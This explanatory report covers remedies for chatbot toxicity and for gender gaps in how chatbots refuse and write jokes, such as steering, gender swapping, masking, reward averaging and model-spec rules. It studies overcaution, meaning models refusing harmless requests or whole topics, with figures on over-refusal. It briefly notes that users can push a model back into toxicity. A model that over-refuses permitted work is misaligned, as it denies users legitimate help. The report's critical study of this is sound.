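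To check this, the researchers measured how closely the model's internal state matched a pattern associated with toxicity. The match weakened over the rounds and then settled. This change can be reversed, although the researchers describe it as irreversible. In another experiment, they inserted an instruction to be more toxic in rounds 2, 5 and 8, and the internal state immediately became much more toxic despite the earlier instructions. A hostile user could presumably cause the same shift by asking the model to be more toxic.

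Self-correction is also slow, because over six rounds the model must write six completions and process a growing conversation. The task is to complete a sentence rather than answer an angry person. A model could also lower its toxicity score by changing what the sentence means.

### Calming users and ending conversations

A product can also try to reduce hostility in users' messages. *Taming Toxic Talk*, the field trial with people who had posted toxic comments, changed its approach between two waves. Among participants who answered the opening question, 29% of conversations included hostility in the first wave and 11% in the second. The share in which people reflected on their behaviour rose from 12% to 34%. Differences between the participants in each wave may explain some of the improvement, but how a chatbot approaches people probably affects how much abuse it gets.

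Apologising may not make users less hostile. Zeng and colleagues found that users of 20 of 23 models were more likely to be hostile just after an apology than after other replies. However, chatbots often apologise because they have given a bad answer, and that answer may have annoyed the user. Models that apologised more often received less hostility overall.

Changing the subject has better support. Dinan and colleagues cite a 2020 study that compared ways of responding to offensive users and found that avoidance led to the fewest repeat offences. But they point out that a reply can reduce repeat offences and still seem to condone what the user said.

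The most drastic measure is to end the conversation. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (August 2025) announced that the two models could do this in the company's consumer chat apps, in extreme cases of persistent abuse. Anthropic developed the feature mainly because it was unsure whether models like Claude have moral status, so reducing toxic replies wasn't the main purpose. According to The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, Claude ends a chat only as a last resort or at the user's request. When the site's reporter tried to provoke Claude into ending a chat, it continued the conversation.

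Anthropic's usage policy now prohibits repeated, needless cruelty toward its models, according to *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026). The rule doesn't cover ordinary frustration, criticism or legitimate testing. *Calling Claude a clanker probably won't cost you your account* (Wojcik, 2026) reports that the rule took effect on 12 November 2026 and that the main penalty is that Claude ends the chat.

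In Guey and colleagues' experiment, neither Claude model ended an abusive conversation in its final reply, but the researchers weren't testing the consumer apps, so the results don't test the chat-ending feature. Judging the feature would require the number of chats it ends, the share it ends by mistake, and a comparison of how the same users behave afterwards. Even a good result wouldn't show that the model had stopped mirroring hostility, because ending a chat only prevents further replies.

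### When the user wants an insult

Some users have good reasons to ask for abuse. A novelist, for example, may need a villain's threats. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the unmodified model produced "You are such a piece of trash, nobody likes you," while the steered model wrote "You are behaving very poorly, and your actions are pushing people away." The steered version is an improvement in an assistant's own voice, but it is too mild for a villain.

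Wang and colleagues needed toxic sentences for research on reducing toxicity. Two Llama models often refused to write them, so the team used Vicuna, which usually complied.

Developers' published rules address part of the objection. Under OpenAI's rules, models don't swear by default, but context can override this, so the rules could allow a foul-mouthed character. Anthropic's new rule is about how users treat Claude, so it doesn't determine what they may ask Claude to write.

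The objection is convincing when the target is fictional or willing, like the user who wanted a pirate's insults, but much weaker for the real people insulted in Grok's posts about the Hillsborough disaster. A filter that scores only the output can't distinguish these cases, because the same words can be harmless in a novel and cruel in a public reply.

In a trial that varied the user's tone and the task separately, a good method would reduce insults in answers to angry users who want a formula fixed, without changing the lines a polite user requests for a villain. Instructions may suit this better than steering, because a system prompt can tell the model to be courteous to the user but write characters as requested, whereas a fixed shift in 36 attention heads affects both the assistant's own voice and the villain's.

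## Trials of ways to make answers even-handed between genders

A chatbot that refuses more jokes about women than about men can become even-handed by refusing fewer jokes about women or more jokes about men. A developer has to decide how the model should handle each kind of request before choosing a remedy. There is less evidence on remedies than on the gaps between genders, and much of it comes from trials that measured toxicity, stereotypes or refusals without comparing women with men.

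### Equal rates, different answers

Suppose users send a chatbot 100 harmless requests for jokes about women and 100 for jokes about men. The table uses invented numbers to show an unequal starting point and three ways to remove the gap.

| Model | Refused, women | Refused, men | Gap | Jokes told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any remedy | 40 | 10 | 30 points | 150 |
| Refuses everything | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
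| Refuses some of each | 25 | 25 | 0 | 150 |
| Refuses nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |

A test that measures only the gap gives the last three models the same perfect score, even though one of them is useless for jokes. The third model tells as many jokes as before and has only moved 15 refusals from women to men.

Even the last model may treat the two groups differently in the jokes it writes. Suppose that before the remedy, 15 of its 60 jokes about women relied on a stereotype (25%), as did 9 of its 90 jokes about men (10%). If the remedy adds 40 jokes about women, 35 of them stereotyped, and 10 about men, one of them stereotyped, the shares become 50% and 10%. Closing the gap in refusals would then widen the gap in stereotypes from 15 points to 40, because the earlier refusals had hidden part of the problem.

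A fair test therefore has to report refusals of harmless and cruel requests separately, and then compare the jokes themselves. By Kim and colleagues' standard, a chatbot should refuse close to 0% of harmless requests and close to 100% of cruel ones for both genders.

### Refusing to answer

Refusal is the simplest way to stop a model from repeating a stereotype. In *Do language models have an issue with gender?*, an article about a study at the Oxford Internet Institute, Hafner (2025) writes that early language models answered "What is a woman?" with misogynistic stereotypes, while modern ones refuse to answer. This is an observation without counts, so it doesn't show how many current chatbots refuse the question. But it does show that refusal also withholds information from people who ask in good faith.

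Hafner, Ana Valdivia and Luc Rocher then looked for bias that such fixes leave in place. They tested 16 models, including versions of GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, by having them complete sentences about gender. All of them associated gender closely with biology, and the association was stronger in larger models. After "The person that has testosterone is", the models strongly favoured "a man". Llama and Mistral often gave "nonbinary" or "genderqueer" a lower probability than random words such as "windshield" or "pepperoni".

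The rarity of "genderqueer" in ordinary text could explain some of that, although a rare word that fits a sentence should still rank above a common one that doesn't. Rarity less easily explains why, across 110 terms for illnesses, the models associated transgender and gender-diverse people with mental conditions more than physical ones.

Hafner concludes that the fixes are "surface-level". The completions show that stereotyped associations can persist inside a model, but not how often a chatbot acts on them. A model might link testosterone with men and still write equally good jokes about both genders. The practical worry is that a request for salary advice or a bedtime story wouldn't trigger a refusal, so the answer could still be biased.

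Kim and colleagues describe another harm of refusing jokes, which they call "allocational" because some people lose access to a useful creative tool. A woman who writes comedy about women would lose more from these refusals than a man who writes about men. The researchers also link their results to the "hyperconservatism hypothesis", the idea that strongly training a model to hold back can suppress its social reasoning too. Grok's smaller gaps in refusals fit this idea, but Grok differs from the other models in too many ways for the comparison to test it.

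### How a rule about a name creates the gap

Nobody has to write a rule against jokes about women for a model to learn one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's training examples include 100 requests that mention women and 100 that mention men. Of those about women, 90 are demeaning and come with a refusal, while 10 are harmless and come with an answer. Of those about men, 30 are demeaning and 70 are harmless. Then

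P(refusal | "women") = 90 ÷ 100 = 90%

P(refusal | "men") = 30 ÷ 100 = 30%

Every label is correct, and the developer has treated the genders alike in each case. But the word "women" is still a good predictor of refusal, and a model that relies on it will refuse some harmless requests. Kim and Kim's experiment with "shoot" and "money" showed that training can produce such a shortcut.

*Training on gender-swapped examples* is the most direct answer. The developer copies each example, swaps the genders and keeps the label. The words "men" and "women" now each appear in 120 demeaning requests and 80 harmless ones, so the probability of refusal is 120 ÷ 200 = 60% for each. This closes the gap in the data, but "men" is now twice as strong a cue for refusal as it was, so the swap alone could make the chatbot refuse more harmless jokes about men.

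Adding 400 harmless requests with answers for each gender would lower both figures to 120 ÷ 600 = 20%. The requests need to contain the words that trigger refusals, because ordinary questions and answers removed only some of the needless refusals in Xue and colleagues' experiment.

Swapping also copies some labels that shouldn't carry over. A joke about women being bad at driving relies on an old stereotype, but the same joke about men mostly doesn't. A developer who thinks this matters would have to check the swapped examples by hand.

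### Hiding gender from the model

*Masking* replaces names, pronouns and other signs of gender with neutral ones before the model answers. If gender appears nowhere else in the prompt, the two versions become identical:

P(answer | masked prompt about a woman) = P(answer | masked prompt about a man)

No trial is needed to show that men and women get the same answers, apart from chance, when their prompts are identical. In Born and colleagues' second study, for example, masking the candidate's first name and pronouns would have removed the salary gap, apart from chance. Masking wouldn't determine the new salary, though, which could be the one the model had recommended for men or the one for women.

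The guarantee fails when other details reveal gender, such as a past job at a girls' school. Masking also does harm when the answer should depend on gender.

Developers can't mask gender throughout a joke request, because "tell me a joke about people" is a different request. They could instead mask it only when deciding whether to refuse. One model would receive "write a joke that mocks a [person] for being lazy" and decide whether to allow it, and a second would write the joke with the gender restored. The blank templates in Kim and colleagues' study already have this form. Refusals at the first stage would be equal by design, but the second model could still refuse or write a harsher joke about one gender. The first model also couldn't detect that a joke about bad driving draws on a stereotype of women.

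### Telling the model to be even-handed

Adding an instruction takes less work than any of these methods, since a developer only has to add a line to the system prompt. Telling the model to write harmless jokes and refuse demeaning ones, whichever group they are about, would work better than "Treat men and women alike", which a model can obey by refusing jokes about either.

Tests of related instructions suggest that asking a model to be even-handed would help modestly. Asking for inoffensive punchlines only partly reduced stereotypes in Dogra and colleagues' study. Gao and Kreiss found that merely mentioning gender in a prompt often changed a model's choice of pronoun, so an instruction about fairness can probably change an answer, but it could also make the model more cautious about both genders.

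A multiple-choice test is a weak check on an instruction like this. If one of the options is "not enough information", a model can score well by choosing it whenever a question mentions gender. That habit is useful for ambiguous questions, but the closest equivalent for a joke request is a refusal.

### Changing the rewards

*Preference training on matched pairs* is meant to make the model give the same kinds of answer about both genders. The developer marks a joke as better than a refusal for a harmless request about women and for the matching request about men. For cruel requests about either gender, the developer marks the refusal as better.

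The reward model can undermine this if it gives a bonus to answers that fit the gender in the prompt, as the one that Demir and colleagues examined did. One way to remove the bonus is to score each answer *y* under both prompts and use the average:

average reward(*y*) = ½ × [reward(*y*, male prompt) + reward(*y*, female prompt)]

Now *y* gets the same score whichever gender the user named, but averaging doesn't determine whether both users get the joke. Suppose the reward model scores a joke about men 1.0 point above a refusal, but a joke about women 0.4 points below one. The joke's average score is then (1.0 − 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0.3 points above the refusal's. If the joke about women scored 1.4 points below a refusal instead, the joke's average would be 0.2 points below the refusal's, and training would push the model to refuse both.

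The same averaging would worsen answers that should differ. About 15% of Demir and colleagues' matched pairs needed different answers, so a developer would have to exclude such pairs before averaging.

### Editing internal activity

A developer can also change the model's activations as it writes. The simplest version for gender records the activations for many matched prompts, finds the direction *u* (a vector of length 1) that best separates women from men, and removes it:

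new activation = old activation − (old activation · *u*) × *u*

The term in brackets measures how far the activation points along *u*. After the change, that amount is zero for every prompt, so the later parts of the model can't use this direction to distinguish the genders.

This edit removes too much for a joke, because a model that can't tell whether the user asked about women or men may write about the wrong group. The edit makes more sense for salary advice, where the model doesn't need this information, but it may still miss part of the bias. The associations with hormones and illnesses that Hafner describes suggest that a model can connect gender with many other ideas, and these may not all lie along one direction.

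The table compares results relevant to these remedies. None of these results measures whether a remedy closes the gap between refusal rates for jokes about women and jokes about men.

| Approach | Result | Type of output |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to avoid offence | Dogra and colleagues: stereotyped jokes fell from 60.9% to 51.6% in OLMo-2 13B | Open-ended punchlines |
| Instruction to revise an answer | Liu and colleagues: Zephyr 7B reached its best result on social bias in one round | Multiple choice |
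| More harmless training examples | Xue and colleagues: refusals of harmless requests fell from 100% to 71% in a version of Llama 3 | Open-ended requests |
| Ordinary reward training, without matched pairs | Demir and colleagues: differences between groups widened | Open-ended answers |
| Steering a few attention heads | Wang and colleagues: toxicity scores on the most toxic prompts fell by 10% to 23% in four models | Open-ended continuations |

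The result from Demir and colleagues is the most relevant because it concerns differences between groups. It also shows that a developer can't rely on ordinary training to remove those differences. The steering result concerns only toxicity, and the method made the models worse at maths, so a version for gender would need to be tested for the same problem.

### What developers' rules require

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) prohibits hateful content about protected groups, including slurs, insults and language that "demeans or dehumanizes". It lists gender as a protected trait without distinguishing between women and men. The rule is root-level, so neither developers nor users can override it, but it allows critical and educational discussion of hateful material.

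Under a weaker rule, which users can override, models should not be gratuitously abusive to individuals. In one example, a "short and balding computer science professor" asks for a roast. The approved answer mocks the professor's height and hairline, and OpenAI labels a refusal a violation. In another pair of examples, about roommate advertisements, the model should leave out "no white people" but include "no parents", because OpenAI treats race as a protected trait and parenthood as an ordinary preference.

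OpenAI also tells its models to refuse only when a rule requires it. Together, these rules mean a model should write a harmless joke about either gender and refuse a demeaning one about either. Refusing "tell me a joke about women" would be an error, even if the model also refused the joke about men. Declining to answer "What is a woman?" because the topic is controversial would go against another guideline, which treats avoiding a polarising topic as a form of agenda.

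The rules are less clear about mild stereotypes. A model has to classify a joke about women taking too long to get ready as demeaning or not, and it may apply a stricter threshold to jokes about women than to jokes about men while following the same written rule. The rule on hate also makes no exception for users who want jokes at the expense of their own gender, though the models in Kim and colleagues' study were often more lenient in such cases.

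The closest example to a matched prompt is in a separate rule on fairness. In it, a user asks the model to score Mike's proof of the Pythagorean theorem, gets a 5, then submits the same proof under the name Maria. The second score must also be 5. But this rule is about helping users make decisions, so applying it to jokes is an inference. The example is also an easy test, because the model can see its earlier score in the same conversation.

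On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision that reorganises the rules around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them philosophically and practically similar. A reversal on jokes is therefore unlikely, though the wording of individual rules may have changed. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. For jokes, the difficult cases are mild stereotypes, since a model needs little guidance on puns or slurs.

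Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment. It published a new constitution for Claude on 21 January 2026, an 84-page document written mainly for Claude (Mor, Abend and colleagues, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the company uses the constitution directly in training to create examples and rank answers, and that the document replaces rigid rules with reasoning from principles. The constitution keeps some absolute limits, such as a ban on helping with bioweapons.

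A model that reasons about the purpose of a request can react less to the word "women". Kim and colleagues favour this approach, arguing that no fixed set of rules can cover every social context. But a model using its own judgment could also rank groups, as they found models doing, whereas a written rule at least gives outsiders something definite to test.

### Do models follow the rules?

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI tests its models against its own rules, using 596 prompts that cover 225 specific requirements. GPT-5 Thinking scores each answer five times from 1 to 7, and an answer counts as compliant if the median score is 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied on 72% of prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. Some of the improvement over GPT-4o is expected, because OpenAI changed the rules after training its older models.

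These percentages can't show whether a model treats men and women alike, because the test grades each answer separately. Suppose one model refuses 15% of harmless requests about women and 5% of those about men, while another refuses 10% of both. If the two kinds of request are equally common, both models comply with 90% of requests. A grader could also approve a score of 4.5 for Maria's proof without seeing that Mike's got a 5.

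The test is also too small to detect a gap in any one area, averaging fewer than three prompts per requirement. Guo and Wolfe call it a "low-resolution view" and warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores don't reflect how often each situation arises in real use. *SpecEval* (2025), by outside researchers, addresses the same problem with a method for auditing how closely models follow their developers' published specifications.

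Kim and colleagues used matched prompts, but they tested a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. OpenAI published these rules later, so the 25-point gap doesn't measure compliance with them. OpenAI has compared answers to users with different names, but those comparisons don't vary the gender named in a joke. To test compliance on jokes, researchers could run Kim and colleagues' 40 harmless templates on a current model, collect several answers to each, count the refusals, and have people compare the jokes.
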